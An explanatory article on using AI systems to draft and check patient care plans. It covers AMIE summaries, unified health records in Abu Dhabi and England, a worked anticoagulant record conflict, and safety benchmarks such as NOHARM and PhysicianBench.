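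The clinicians returned 60 surveys about individual appointments. In 16, they said they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's summary or transcript. In the other 44, they found it helpful in 75% of cases and thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57%. One clinician rated it somewhat harmful. In interviews, clinicians compared the summaries to the work of a third-year medical student and said they could spend more of the visit checking information instead of collecting it. The doctors who watched the chats worried that clinicians might rely too much on AMIE or fixate on its first suggestion.

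### What a doctor who never took the history can check

In the Boston clinic, the clinician still saw the patient and could repeat any question. A doctor who reviews a case only on a screen can't do either, but the transcript makes some errors easy to find. The doctor can check that the note matches what the patient typed, that the diagnosis fits the symptoms, and that the doses are correct. Without the transcript, the doctor could mistake an error in the note for a fact about the patient.

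A question that AMIE didn't ask is harder to notice. In the 60 scenarios, AMIE covered 64% of the listed warning signs, more than either group of clinicians. A good doctor wouldn't need to ask about all of them, but some of the gaps could matter. If AMIE asks the breathless woman only about prescribed medicines, a reviewer who reads just the note will see what looks like a complete list of drugs. A reviewer who reads the transcript might realise that AMIE didn't ask about drugs bought without a prescription, such as her ibuprofen.

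Some facts aren't in the transcript. The woman may type that her ankles are "a bit puffy" when the swelling reaches her knees, or say she takes her tablets when she often forgets. A doctor who met her could press on the swelling or hear her hesitate, but a doctor reading the transcript can't. The reviewer therefore needs to recognise when the plan depends on something only an examination or a conversation can settle.

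AMIE's confidence is a poor guide to which cases need that extra step. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues found that its confidence rose as conversations went on, but that greater confidence did not mean greater accuracy. Its reasoning can also contain errors that don't appear in the finished plan. In one example from the *Nature* paper, it considered teaching a patient with depression about the symptoms of heart attack and stroke, which were irrelevant to the case. The final plan was appropriate, but a referee pointed out that similar errors would sometimes lead to a wrong one.

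Reviewers could stay more independent by reading the transcript and writing down their own diagnosis and any questions AMIE failed to ask before they open its note. That would take longer, and Vedadi and colleagues didn't test it.

Reviewers also need an easy way to contact the patient. Those in the study complained that they couldn't ask patients questions directly, yet they requested a follow-up consultation in only 4 of AMIE's 60 cases. They could have requested many more and still saved time. A review that takes 60% as long as a full text consultation saves doctors time if fewer than 40% of patients then need a full consultation. A two-minute call about the breathless woman's painkillers would use up much less of that saving than a full consultation would.

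## Care plans from unified health records in Abu Dhabi and England

AMIE can plan only from what a patient types. A unified health record combines a patient's data from all the hospitals and clinics that hold it, so it could supply what the patient leaves out. However, the data can be out of date or belong to someone else. Abu Dhabi already has a unified record and an AI assistant that searches it, while England is still planning its record. Neither has announced a system that covers every step from a patient's records to an approved care plan, but researchers and companies have built many of the parts.

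### From scattered records to a plan

The software first has to find every record that belongs to the patient. If it merges the records of two women with the same name and date of birth, one woman's allergies may be listed as the other's. It may also fail to link two records of the same woman, and the missing history is harder to notice because nothing looks odd. Comparing several identifiers, such as patient number, date of birth and address, catches many of these errors. Staff can check the doubtful matches, but this takes time, and the Royal College of Physicians reports that NHS staff already put significant manual effort into getting information into the correct patient's record.

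Next, the software converts everything to a common format. One hospital might record the breathless woman's creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, as 1.5 mg/dL and another might record the same result as 133 µmol/L. If the software drops the units, her kidneys will seem to have suddenly failed. A check for impossible values would catch this. Abbreviations are harder, because "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. When Agweyu and colleagues reviewed the first version of Kenya's AI Consult, they found hallucinations, or made-up details, in 3.4% of visits, and most involved a wrongly expanded abbreviation or drug name. It is safer to keep the original wording beside the converted entry and ask a clinician about anything ambiguous.

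Once the data share a format, the software has to reconcile conflicting entries for medicines and diagnoses. A common error is recording a suspected diagnosis as a confirmed one. For example, an emergency doctor writes "possible heart failure", a clerk enters it as "heart failure", and every later care plan includes treatment for it. To catch this, each entry needs a date, an author and a status such as suspected, confirmed or ruled out. The software should also show conflicting entries to a clinician instead of choosing one without telling them.

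A long record contains far more than a plan needs, so the software then retrieves only part of it and may leave out something important. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes a test at a Dutch hospital in April 2025, in which eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. The LLM's summaries were about as correct as the doctors' and more concise, but less complete. Reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the LLM's, and rejected nine of the LLM's outright. One safeguard is a fixed list of items that the software must look for, such as allergies, blood thinners, kidney function and tests awaiting results. If it finds nothing for an item, it should report that instead of leaving the item out.

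The LLM can now draft goals and actions, each with a person responsible and a date. Every action needs a link to the entry in the patient's record that makes it necessary and another to the guideline that recommends it. As with the passages that CORA cited, a guideline can be genuine and relevant without showing that the action is safe for this patient. The doctor can catch this problem by opening both links, and a conventional prescribing program can separately check doses and interactions.

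The clinician and the patient then have to approve the draft. As with AMIE's drafts, a doctor's approval doesn't guarantee that the plan is safe, but asking the doctor to confirm each new, changed or stopped drug separately makes it harder to accept a whole page at once. Asking the patient to explain the plan in her own words shows whether she understands it and can follow it.

Finally, somebody has to keep the plan up to date. If the woman's kidney function worsens in November, a dose that was right in September may be too high. New test results, hospital stays and prescriptions should trigger a review of the actions they affect. Each version needs a date and a notice that it replaces the last one, or a community nurse may keep working from an old printout.

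Small error rates add up over seven steps. If each step were right for 98% of patients and the errors were independent, all seven would be right for about 87% (0.98⁷), so about one plan in eight would contain an error. A test that covers only the drafting step, using a tidy and accurate case, would miss most of these errors.

### A stopped anticoagulant that still looks current

Suppose that the breathless woman had a blood clot in her leg in January. Her family doctor prescribed apixaban, an anticoagulant, which makes the blood less likely to clot. In March, she went into hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer, and the doctors there stopped the apixaban. They explained this in a discharge letter, which reached the family doctor as a scanned page, but nobody changed her medicines list. In June, a lung clinic pasted that list into a letter of its own. It is now September, and software is drafting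 her care plan from these entries:

| Source | Date | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Family doctor's medicines list | January, no end date | Apixaban twice a day |
| Pharmacy record | February | Last supply of apixaban, enough for 28 days |
| Hospital discharge letter | March | Apixaban stopped because of a bleeding ulcer |
| Lung clinic letter | June | Apixaban among current medicines |

Two simple rules would both give the wrong answer. If the software uses the newest entry, it will follow the lung clinic's letter. If it goes by the majority, it will favour the medicines list and the clinic's letter over the hospital, although the clinic only copied the list. (The Royal College of Physicians warns that copying between notes can introduce inaccuracies and sometimes harm patients.) The draft might then recommend continuing apixaban, with working links to the medicines list and a guideline on leg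 clots. If the doctor approved the plan and renewed the prescription, the woman could bleed again.

A better draft would show all four entries together and mark apixaban as unresolved. The pharmacy record is a useful clue because her last supply should have run out by the end of March, but she could have got more elsewhere, so the doctor still has to ask her. She explains that the hospital told her to stop. When the doctor asks what else she takes, she mentions the ibuprofen, which can cause ulcers and isn't listed in any of the four sources.

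The software would also be unsafe if it deleted a drug whenever it found a letter stopping that drug. Hospitals often pause an anticoagulant for an operation and restart it a few days later, and a patient who stays off it by mistake could develop a dangerous clot. The doctor has to decide whether this woman still needs treatment, perhaps after calling the hospital.

The doctor should then correct the medicines list itself and record when and why the hospital stopped apixaban. If the doctor corrects only the plan, the next update will draw on the old list and put the drug back in the plan.

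### What Abu Dhabi's Malaffi does

Malaffi has connected records from Abu Dhabi's hospitals and clinics since 2019, according to Khaleej Times' *Four billion medical records* (2026). It holds more than four billion records on over 14 million patients, an average of nearly 300 each. They include medical reports, medicines, allergies, laboratory results and scans. A doctor meeting a patient for the first time can see what another hospital found, but may have to search through hundreds of entries.

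Malaffi also shows doctors a risk profile for each patient. The profile estimates the probability of 14 diseases, including diabetes and several cancers, and lists the tests and visits behind each estimate. Doctors can use this list to check, for instance, whether a high blood sugar result came from a day when the patient was taking steroids. Ibrahim Al Jallaf of the emirate's Department of Health said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi uses AI to predict diabetes and cancer risk* (2025) that every hospital and clinic was connected to Malaffi.

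Al Jallaf also said that the tool scans a person's whole record since birth and that people live longer as a result, but he cited no study for the claim about longer lives. Malaffi can include childhood records only if a connected hospital holds them, which is unlikely for an adult who grew up abroad. A care plan can also go wrong if software copies a risk estimate, such as "medium risk of diabetes", into the list of diagnoses.

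On 10 November 2026, the department announced that all physicians in the emirate could use an AI assistant inside Malaffi. Doctors can ask it questions about a patient, retrieve particular results and get a short summary of the patient's history, according to the UAE's news agency (WAM, 2026). Doctors make the clinical decisions and are responsible for checking that the assistant's answers are accurate. A year earlier, Al Jallaf had described a similar assistant as already in use, so the announcement may concern a new version or wider access.

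The assistant runs on Ossi, an AI platform made by the Abu Dhabi health company M42. Ossi has broader functions, such as drafting clinical documents, but the version in Malaffi focuses on searching and summarising. M42 activated Ossi at seven of its own facilities in the UAE and Bahrain in October 2026.

M42 has promised to improve the assistant using physicians' feedback and findings from everyday use, but its announcement gives no error rate. Feedback will reveal some problems, such as slow answers, but doctors can't report an omission they never notice. A stronger evaluation would use records with known contradictions, like the four apixaban entries, and count how often the assistant pointed them out. It would also measure how often doctors opened the original documents, because the assistant may report no allergies when the letter that mentions one is a scan the software can't read.

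Khaleej Times cites a 2025 study of heart failure records in which doctors who used AI summaries were as accurate as before but did not finish their tasks significantly faster overall.

### What England plans

The Royal College of Physicians says most patients in England have data in several electronic records, sometimes within one organisation. Information passes poorly between family doctors and hospitals, and around 6% of acute hospital trusts still rely on paper. In the college's June 2025 survey, 68% of 548 physicians disagreed that the NHS had the right digital infrastructure to introduce AI widely in a way that would make a difference.

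The government wants to join these records into a single patient record. The UK government's *Better patient care as NHS set to introduce Single Patient Record*, a press release from May 2026, describes a bill that would require all NHS providers to share their data. Clinicians in some specialties, including maternity and frailty care, would get better access from 2027. Computer Weekly's *NHS Modernisation Bill promises single patient record by 2028* reports that the government plans to start piloting the record in those two specialties by 2028 and then introduce it across the NHS. The bill had reached the House of Lords by October, and on 1 December the government was still trying to establish the record through it, as PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) notes.

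The bill leaves most of the design open. The King's Fund's *The single patient record explained* describes two options, a single store of everyone's data or a screen that displays data from the existing systems. A doctor might be able to correct the apixaban entry once for everyone in a single store, but with a display, someone would have to correct it in the family doctor's own system, or the old entry would keep appearing.

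The UK government's *20,000 fewer A&E visits a year thanks to single patient record* promises clinicians a complete view of medicines, allergies and prescribing history. The record doesn't exist yet, but the government forecasts that it will save more than £20 million a year in unnecessary spending on medicines. A complete record would help a doctor notice the conflict over apixaban, but somebody would still have to resolve it. The Royal College of Physicians sees an "optimism bias" in the government's plans and wants the NHS to learn from the shared records that some areas already have. The UK government's *10 Year Health Plan working group* (2025) report also calls for common data standards, better infrastructure and a legal framework for sharing.

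England has a separate target for care plans, set out in *Fit for the future* (2025), the UK government's ten-year plan for the NHS. The government aims for 95% of people with complex needs to have an agreed care plan by 2027. According to the full version of the plan, only about 20% of people with a long-term condition have one now. These figures don't show how far the NHS is from its target because they cover different groups. Many people with a long-term condition, such as mild asthma, don't have complex needs.

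The 2027 deadline is likely to come before the single patient record is widely available, so staff will probably have to write most of these plans from today's fragmented records. An LLM could help by drafting a plausible plan in a minute, but that would also make it easier to meet a target that counts plans with bad ones. The NHS could check a random sample of plans against the original records and ask those patients whether they had agreed to them.

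Researchers have shown that part of the technical work is possible. The University of Oxford's *Healthcare AI has a trust problem* describes a project that converted 6.8 million patient records from family practices, with linked hospital and death data, into a format ready for analysis. Its clinicians, patients and designers also developed three prototypes, including one that adjusts drug doses to a patient's kidney function. The project's tools have not yet been tested live in NHS trusts.

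### Tests of plans written by AI

*Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* (Sarvari, Al-fagih and colleagues, November 2025) describes how Rhazes Clinician, a commercial assistant for doctors, drafts a plan. GPT-4.1 reads the patient's data and lists possible diagnoses. For each diagnosis, the software searches 9,559 articles from StatPearls, a peer-reviewed medical reference, and picks the four most relevant passages. GPT-4.1 then uses the patient's data and these passages to write a plan that covers tests, treatment, supportive care and risks, with links to the articles.

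Searching separately for each diagnosis makes it less likely that one condition will crowd out another, but the software won't search for a condition that GPT-4.1 leaves off its list.

The medically qualified authors wrote 21 test cases and ran each one three times. An LLM judged whether each plan was clinically appropriate and whether its references were correct, properly formatted and free of duplicates. Of the 63 plans, 62 met all four criteria, and the other failed only because its references were in the wrong order.

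This shows that the software can cite real sources reliably, but it is weak evidence that the plans are safe. The judge was an LLM, which may miss the same problems as the LLM that wrote the plans. Three of the six authors worked for Rhazes AI. Each of the 21 cases was run three times with very little variation, so the effective sample was closer to 21 than to 63. Even if none of 21 plans had a clinical fault, the true rate of faulty plans could be as high as about 13%. The links led to StatPearls, so they could help a doctor check the medical advice but not whether a patient still took apixaban.

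Sarvari and colleagues used real hospital data for a different task: identifying the diagnosis codes that a Boston hospital had billed for 958 admissions. The Rhazes method suggested about 143 codes per admission and found 20.6% of the billed ones on average, compared with 18.0% for GPT-4.1 alone. The data lacked clinical notes and examination findings, and bills often leave out real diagnoses, so these figures can't show what share of a patient's illnesses a plan would miss. But the low figures suggest that success on 21 written cases may not carry over to real records.

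*Beyond accuracy*, published in October 2026, used 120 real cases of women who had recently given birth. ChatGPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3 each wrote a nursing care plan for every case, and experts rated the plans. ChatGPT scored 5.00 for safety on every plan, and DeepSeek averaged 3.61. Because ChatGPT's safety scores were all the same, they can't show whether some of its plans were safer than others. DeepSeek scored slightly higher for fitting the plan to the individual (4.24 against 4.07). This part of the study compared the models only with each other, so it doesn't show whether nurses would have written better plans.

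Older models did much worse with complicated prescriptions. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, clinicians wrote eight intensive-care cases and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 to improve the patients' drug treatment. Seven clinicians reviewed the results. Depending on the model, they found a median of 4.1 to 6.9 medication errors per regimen, and between 16.3% and 57.1% of the regimens included a life-threatening recommendation. All four models date from 2022 or 2023, so current ones would probably make fewer errors. But intensive-care patients take many drugs that interact, and few studies have tested newer models on such cases.

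Doctors with an LLM in the health record system seem to use it mostly for simpler work. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a one-month pilot of an LLM assistant with 28 physicians at a Belgian university hospital. The assistant ran on the hospital's own computers, and 64% of the physicians used it every day. They mostly asked it to summarise records, find information and draft notes.

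The systems in Abu Dhabi, England and these studies are at very different stages:

| System | Stage in late 2026 | Does it draft care plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaffi's records and risk profile | In use | No |
| Malaffi's assistant | In use, evaluation promised | No, it retrieves and summarises |
| Ossi at M42's own facilities | In use at seven sites | It drafts clinical documents |
| Rhazes Clinician | In use, according to its developers | Yes |
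| Belgian hospital assistant | Piloted for one month in the published study | It drafts notes |
| Oxford project's tools | Prototypes | No |
| England's single patient record | Planned, with first access from 2027 | No |
| Care plans in the NHS App | Planned for 2028 | Patients will be able to draft their own |

### What only the patient can add

Even an accurate record contains mostly what clinicians measured, diagnosed and prescribed. It usually has a field for the dose of a drug but may have none for what a patient is willing to tolerate. If a patient tells a nurse that she never wants to go back into hospital, the nurse may mention it only in a letter that nobody reads again. The patient may also change her mind, so the record needs to show when she expressed the preference.

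Some patients withhold information from their records. *Mental health patients are declining treatment* (2026), a post on the political blog Liberal England, quotes a patient who told the Guardian that staff had shared private conversations "with no medical justification". The patient said that losing confidentiality this way can make people much less willing to engage with care. One patient's account doesn't show how common this is, but it suggests that sharing records more widely could make them less complete.

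The government promises audit trails for the single patient record. However, the blog also quotes Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, as telling the House of Lords that NHS England had no date for letting patients see in the NHS App who had opened their records. Patients who could see this might be more willing to tell a doctor something sensitive.

Clinicians therefore have to learn patients' preferences through conversation, preferably before the software drafts the plan. A patient who sees a finished plan first may only correct details instead of saying what she wants. The UK government expects patients to help create every care plan, and wants unpaid carers involved through meetings in which family, friends and carers make decisions together. LLMs may help patients prepare. *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2026)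 studied whether LLMs can use a patient's record to write questions for the patient to ask a clinician.

For the breathless woman, software might set the goal of losing two kilograms of fluid. She might care more about walking to her sister's house. She might also skip her fluid tablets on days she takes the bus, because they make her need the toilet. A doctor who didn't know this might raise the dose when the tablets didn't seem to work. Once she explains, they can agree that she will take the tablets after she gets home on those days. The plan would then include her own goal and a treatment she is likely to follow.

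The patient can point out that she no longer takes apixaban or that nobody can drive her to a blood test on Tuesdays, but she can't be expected to notice that a dose is too high for her kidneys. The doctor is therefore still responsible for checking the plan, even if the patient has agreed to it.

The patient can also accept part of a plan and refuse the rest. If she decides against a drug, the doctor should record her decision, her reason and when to discuss it again. Otherwise, the next update may add the drug back as if it had been left out by mistake.

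## Testing AI care recommendations for harm

Tests of AI-written care plans often give each plan one overall rating, but a plan can rate well and still leave out a blood test that would have kept the patient out of hospital. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a benchmark that scores each recommendation separately, by how much harm could result from making it or leaving it out.

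### How 100 consultations became 4,249 options

The NOHARM cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the record. Three doctors picked 149 candidates from a collection of 4,356 and changed details such as exact ages and test results so that nobody could identify the patients. After specialists reviewed the candidates, 100 cases remained, ten in each of ten specialties.

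To find out what a doctor or an AI might recommend, the researchers asked eight LLMs for good and bad ideas on every case. This produced 17,278 options, many near-duplicates, such as "order HIV blood test" and "order HIV screen". A doctor merged the near-duplicates with the help of two LLMs, leaving 4,249 options, about 42 per case.

Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, then rated each option from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 mean that leaving the option out could cause mild, moderate and severe harm, respectively. Ratings of 3, 2 and 1 mean that carrying it out could cause mild, moderate and severe harm. Ratings from 4 to 6 mean the option's benefits and risks are about even. Leaving out an option rated 7 or more is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all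 three doctors agreed that it was.

An LLM matches each written plan to the options and calculates a score. A severe item has a weight of 24, a moderate one 8 and a mild one 1. The ratings below are invented.

| Option for the breathless woman | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the ibuprofen | 9 | 24 |
| Repeat the kidney test | 8 | 8 |
| Weigh herself every day | 7 | 1 |
| Start steroid tablets | 2 | 8 |

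Suppose a plan includes the kidney test, the daily weighing and the steroids, but doesn't mention ibuprofen. It earns 9 of the 33 points for needed actions (27%). Its recommendations carry 17 points in total, 9 of them for good actions (53%). The score is the harmonic mean of these two percentages, 36%. Adding an instruction to stop the ibuprofen would raise it to 89%, even though the plan would still wrongly include the steroids. A hospital that uses such a score should therefore also read the list of errors behind it.

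### What the models left out

The first version of the study tested 31 models. The worst model made at least one potentially severe error in 22.2% of cases, and the best in about 9%. Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors. Choosing options at random would have made that share 63.9%, so the mix of options explains much of it but not all.

In the 2026 version, which added newer models, the models' plans had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions caused more than 80% of severe errors. Doing nothing was worse than any model, with the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with about 29% in the first version. Doing nothing can't have become more dangerous, so changes to the test must explain the rise, and comparing the two versions doesn't measure how much the models improved.

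These percentages describe what could happen if someone followed the AI's reply as a complete plan, not how often patients were injured. The grading is also strict, because it often counts an action as missing when the plan only implies it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up.

In the first version, models recommended an average of 5 to 14 actions per case, and this number had no clear relationship with how many harmful errors they made. Models were safest when they showed moderate restraint, avoiding most doubtful tests and treatments without dropping necessary ones.

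Other benchmarks are a poor guide to which model is safest. Safety scores correlated moderately (0.61 to 0.64) with scores on a test of graduate-level science and with ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two answers, so each leaves about 60% of the variation in safety scores unexplained. Scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, did not significantly predict safety.

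A second AI can catch some of these errors. In the 2026 version, having one model review another's plan helped when the final reviewer was strong, but a weak final reviewer could make a good plan worse. Review by a different model improved the score by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review did.

### One hundred and one doctors and GPT-5.4

In April 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 101 fully trained doctors, nearly all in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases. For two cases, the doctors could use web searches and medical reference sites but no AI. For two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything, including commercial medical AI. The order of these three conditions varied between doctors, and each condition produced 202 of the 606 plans.

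Doctors with GPT-5.4 scored higher than doctors with conventional resources, but lower than the leading models working alone. The score gives most weight to the most harmful errors, so AI seems to have made the doctors' plans safer, and the leading models' plans were safer still.

Many doctors made little use of the AI. They could use it for 404 of the plans but messaged the supplied GPT-5.4 for only 222, although some used other AI products under the third condition. When they did message GPT-5.4, they sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and they left many of its appropriate suggestions out of their final plans. Doctors who used AI did better than those who didn't, but they chose whether to use it, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in how hard their cases were.

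The doctors also thought of useful actions that GPT-5.4 missed. If they had added every GPT-5.4 suggestion to their own plans, the combined plans would, by calculation, have outscored both the doctors' plans and GPT-5.4's. A good review would keep the doctors' useful actions and add GPT-5.4's.

The comparison with AI alone may be unfair to the doctors. As in the earlier vignette trials, they could lose points for steps they took for granted and didn't write down. The options also came from LLMs, so a doctor's good idea could earn no points if none of the eight models had suggested it. And the doctors were generalists answering specialist questions, when in practice they would be waiting for the specialist's reply.

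### Agents that work through a patient's record

NOHARM gives the model a written question, but a care-plan tool has to find the facts in a patient's record and may also place orders. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests both abilities with 100 tasks based on real consultations in 21 specialties. The AI agent works in a simulated record system that holds altered records of real patients, where it can search for results and notes, order tests, prescribe drugs and write documents. A typical task takes 27 such steps.

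The researchers divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints, and an agent must pass every checkpoint in a task to complete it. For prescriptions and other orders, software checks whether the record contains them. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 32% and 18%.

| Stage | Invented example of a failure | Share of failed checkpoints |
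|---|---|---|
| Finding data | Never opens the kidney specialist's letter | 12% |
| Reasoning | Picks the right drug but gives no monitoring plan | 50% |
| Acting | Writes "repeat kidney test" in the note but doesn't order it | 19% |
| Documenting | Leaves the warning about ibuprofen out of the plan | 18% |

These averages show that fixing one stage wouldn't be enough. They can't identify the hardest stage, because a stage with more checkpoints has more chances to fail. Most reasoning failures in the two leading models were incomplete answers that lacked a dose, a follow-up test or a caution, and plainly wrong conclusions were rare. This agrees with NOHARM's finding that omissions cause most of the potential harm.

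Failures to act are especially hard for a reviewing doctor to catch. If the note says that the woman needs a kidney test next week, the plan looks right even if no one ordered the test. The doctor needs to see a list of the orders beside the note. Some agents also contradicted the record. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, said a patient was not taking a stomach-acid drug when the record listed one.

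An agent must pass every checkpoint to complete a task, so its completion rate looks worse than its performance on individual steps. With an average of 6.7 checkpoints per task, an agent that passed each one 89% of the time would complete about 46% of tasks, if its failures were independent. That is still too unreliable for unsupervised work. Liu and colleagues compared the models only with one another, so their results don't show how many tasks a busy doctor would complete under the same rule. Newer models have come out since May 2026.

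### Right diagnoses reached by unsafe routes

Hospital patients need new decisions every day as results arrive, so an AI could advise something dangerous on the first day and still name the right disease at discharge. It would then get full marks on a test of the final diagnosis. In a November preprint, *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern by replaying 300 patients' cases one stage at a time. At each stage, the AI was given only the facts known by then and had to choose tests, treatment and where the patient should go next.

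An LLM rated every decision for potential harm. Three people with clinical backgrounds also rated each decision in a sample of 300 complete paths, and senior doctors settled their large disagreements. The results below come from these human ratings.

| Source of cases | Decision points per case | Correct diagnoses reached through a potentially harmful decision |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching vignettes | 2.7 | 39.6% |
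| Heart patients at a Chinese hospital | 4.8 | 55.2% |
| Heart patients at a US hospital | 5.8 | 76.2% |

A longer stay gives an AI more chances to make a harmful decision, which explains part of the difference. Chen and colleagues also ran their strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only on the Chinese hospital's cases. It reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of them, but 35.2% of those paths included a potentially harmful decision. Across all the systems, the most common failure was leaving out an urgent action.

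Whether an error is "potentially harmful" is a matter of judgement. When ten raters scored the same 50 errors, they agreed only slightly better than chance on which could cause moderate or severe harm. They were told to judge each decision on the facts then available, but they also knew the final diagnosis, which can make an early decision look worse than it did at the time. The audit rated only AI systems, so it doesn't show how often doctors' decisions would have failed the same test.

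Chen and colleagues then tested whether correcting an error returns the case to safe care. They stopped the AI at its first error in 150 cases, gave it different kinds of feedback, and let it continue. It fixed the error in 24.8% of cases when told only that its decision had been rejected, compared with 73.6% when told the problem, the right action and the reason. An override button that sends no explanation is therefore a weak way to correct an AI that will keep advising on the same patient.

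However, a new potentially harmful problem appeared within the next two decisions in 30.2% of cases after the fuller correction, compared with 19.7% after a bare rejection. Only 39.6% of cases with the fuller correction ended with the error fixed, a defensible next decision and no new harm. The researchers suspect that the AI kept applying a correction after the facts had changed. For example, a doctor might tell it to withhold the woman's fluid tablets until her kidney result is back. If the result is good and the AI still withholds the tablets, fluid will build up in her lungs. A doctor who corrects an AI should say how long the correction applies and check the next decision too.

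The researchers had already found the errors and prepared the corrections. In practice, a doctor would first have to notice the errors, so review would probably achieve 73.6% at best.

### Recommendations that say when they should change

One way to keep advice from going out of date is to state the conditions it depends on. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes MedGPT Clinical Explorer, which lists several reasonable treatments, the conditions each requires, and what to do if they aren't met.

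One of its cases was a 68-year-old whose lung cancer seemed to have returned after surgery. The patient also had scarred lungs and needed constant oxygen, so radiotherapy might control the tumour but permanently damage the lungs. The system ranked cautious local radiotherapy first and listed checks to do beforehand, including a low-risk biopsy and lung function tests. If the checks supported radiotherapy, it would go ahead; if not, the patient would get gentler treatment aimed at comfort. If the answer stayed unclear, the doctors would keep to the cautious option and reassess.

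A reviewing doctor can check a plan with stated conditions more easily than a bare recommendation, because each condition refers to a fact in the record or to a test that nobody has done yet. The next doctor can also use the conditions to see when to stop following the plan.

Wang and colleagues had 250 doctors from 98 institutions each write strategies for nine cases, three without help, three with a search tool and three with the system. Twenty senior specialists had specified what a good strategy for each case should contain. Doctors scored 53.4 out of 100 without help, 61.1 with the search tool and 66.3 with the system. The search tool and the system used the same medical sources, so the 5.2-point difference between them (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.9) probably came from how the system organised the information.

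The system alone scored 19 points higher than the doctors who used it, and its answers were shorter, so length doesn't explain its lead. But the score is questionable. When the researchers deleted relevant content from the system's answers, the score fell in only 20 of 36 tests and rose in 15. AI judges did the scoring, and the researchers had already used all the cases in development or earlier evaluation. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the system.

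The conditions in the plans were sometimes faulty. The researchers changed key facts in existing cases to create 48 new versions, and the system's plan met every requirement in only 13. In 12 it had a clear gap, most often about what had to happen first, the order of steps, or what to do if the first choice failed. A doctor who approves a conditional plan has to check its conditions as carefully as the actions it recommends.

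### Why the experts' answers need checking

All these tests compare the AI's recommendation with a reference answer, so a good recommendation can be marked as an error if the reference answer is wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) checked MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. The benchmark's makers had used GPT-4 to extract the facts behind the reference answers. At least 27% of the reference answers in the test set were probably wrong or impossible to work out from the notes.

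The researchers had an AI system recalculate the answers without seeing the originals. Doctors then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers themselves, and agreed with 20% of the original answers and 74% of the new ones. Because these 50 were the worst disagreements, the original answers were more accurate than this overall. But marking current models against the original answers made them look 16 to 23 percentage points less accurate than they were.

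Human experts make mistakes too, and they can share the same habits. The NOHARM raters' scores fell within three neighbouring points for 95.5% of the clearly good or bad options. That agreement is reassuring, but most of the raters came from academic hospitals. A rural doctor might reasonably rate an urgent scan lower if the scanner is four hours away.

A hospital can reduce these problems by having at least two doctors write reference answers separately, before they see any AI output. When a strong model's answer differs from the reference answer, a third doctor should review the case without knowing where each answer came from. The hospital should also check a sample of the cases where all the answers match, since the doctors and the model can make the same mistake. It should update the reference answers when guidelines change.

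### From old cases to routine use

A tool that passes these tests has reached only the first stage. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out a sequence of stages for AI that helps choose heart-rhythm drugs, and a care-plan tool could follow much the same order.

| Stage | What it can establish | Evidence of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Whether plans for past cases are safe and complete | NOHARM, PhysicianBench, the decision-path audit, the lung-cancer study |
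| Silent running | Whether the tool copes with today's records | None of these studies |
| Supervised pilot | Whether clinicians can use it and catch its errors | AMIE in the Boston clinic, the Belgian record assistant |
| Randomised trial | Whether care or health improves | AI Consult in Kenya |
| Monitoring after updates | Whether it stays safe | Repeats of the earlier tests |

NOHARM's study of 101 doctors falls between the first and third stages, because it tested how doctors use AI but involved no patients.

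A hospital should use its own records for the retrospective test, including contradictory ones like the four apixaban entries, and keep the cases secret. Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases, then deliberately trained or prompted two systems on that 30%. Both systems did almost perfectly on the published cases and clearly worse on the rest.

In silent running, the tool writes plans for current patients but their clinicians don't see them. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS service that tested chest X-ray software this way, then used the results to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents. For care plans, this stage would reveal how often records arrive late, lack a medicines list or belong to a kind of patient the tool can't handle. It can't show whether patients would have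 done better under the plans, because nobody follows them.

The hospital also needs to decide in advance what to do if the silent tool flags a danger that the doctor has missed. In Kenya, the software logged red alerts about a patient who later died, but nobody in the clinic could see them. A separate clinician could check the most serious disagreements each day and phone the ward when necessary. Hospitals have little formal guidance on such questions, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that methods for silent testing vary widely.

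In a supervised pilot, a few trained clinicians use the tool and approve every action before it takes effect. DECIDE-AI, a guideline from Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, covers what researchers should report about studies at this stage. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces its checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers should describe:

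- the patients, their condition and how clinicians treat it now
- who will use the AI and at what point in the patient's care
- the type of algorithm, the setting, and the number of patients and users
- the main outcomes, including the benefit they hope patients will get
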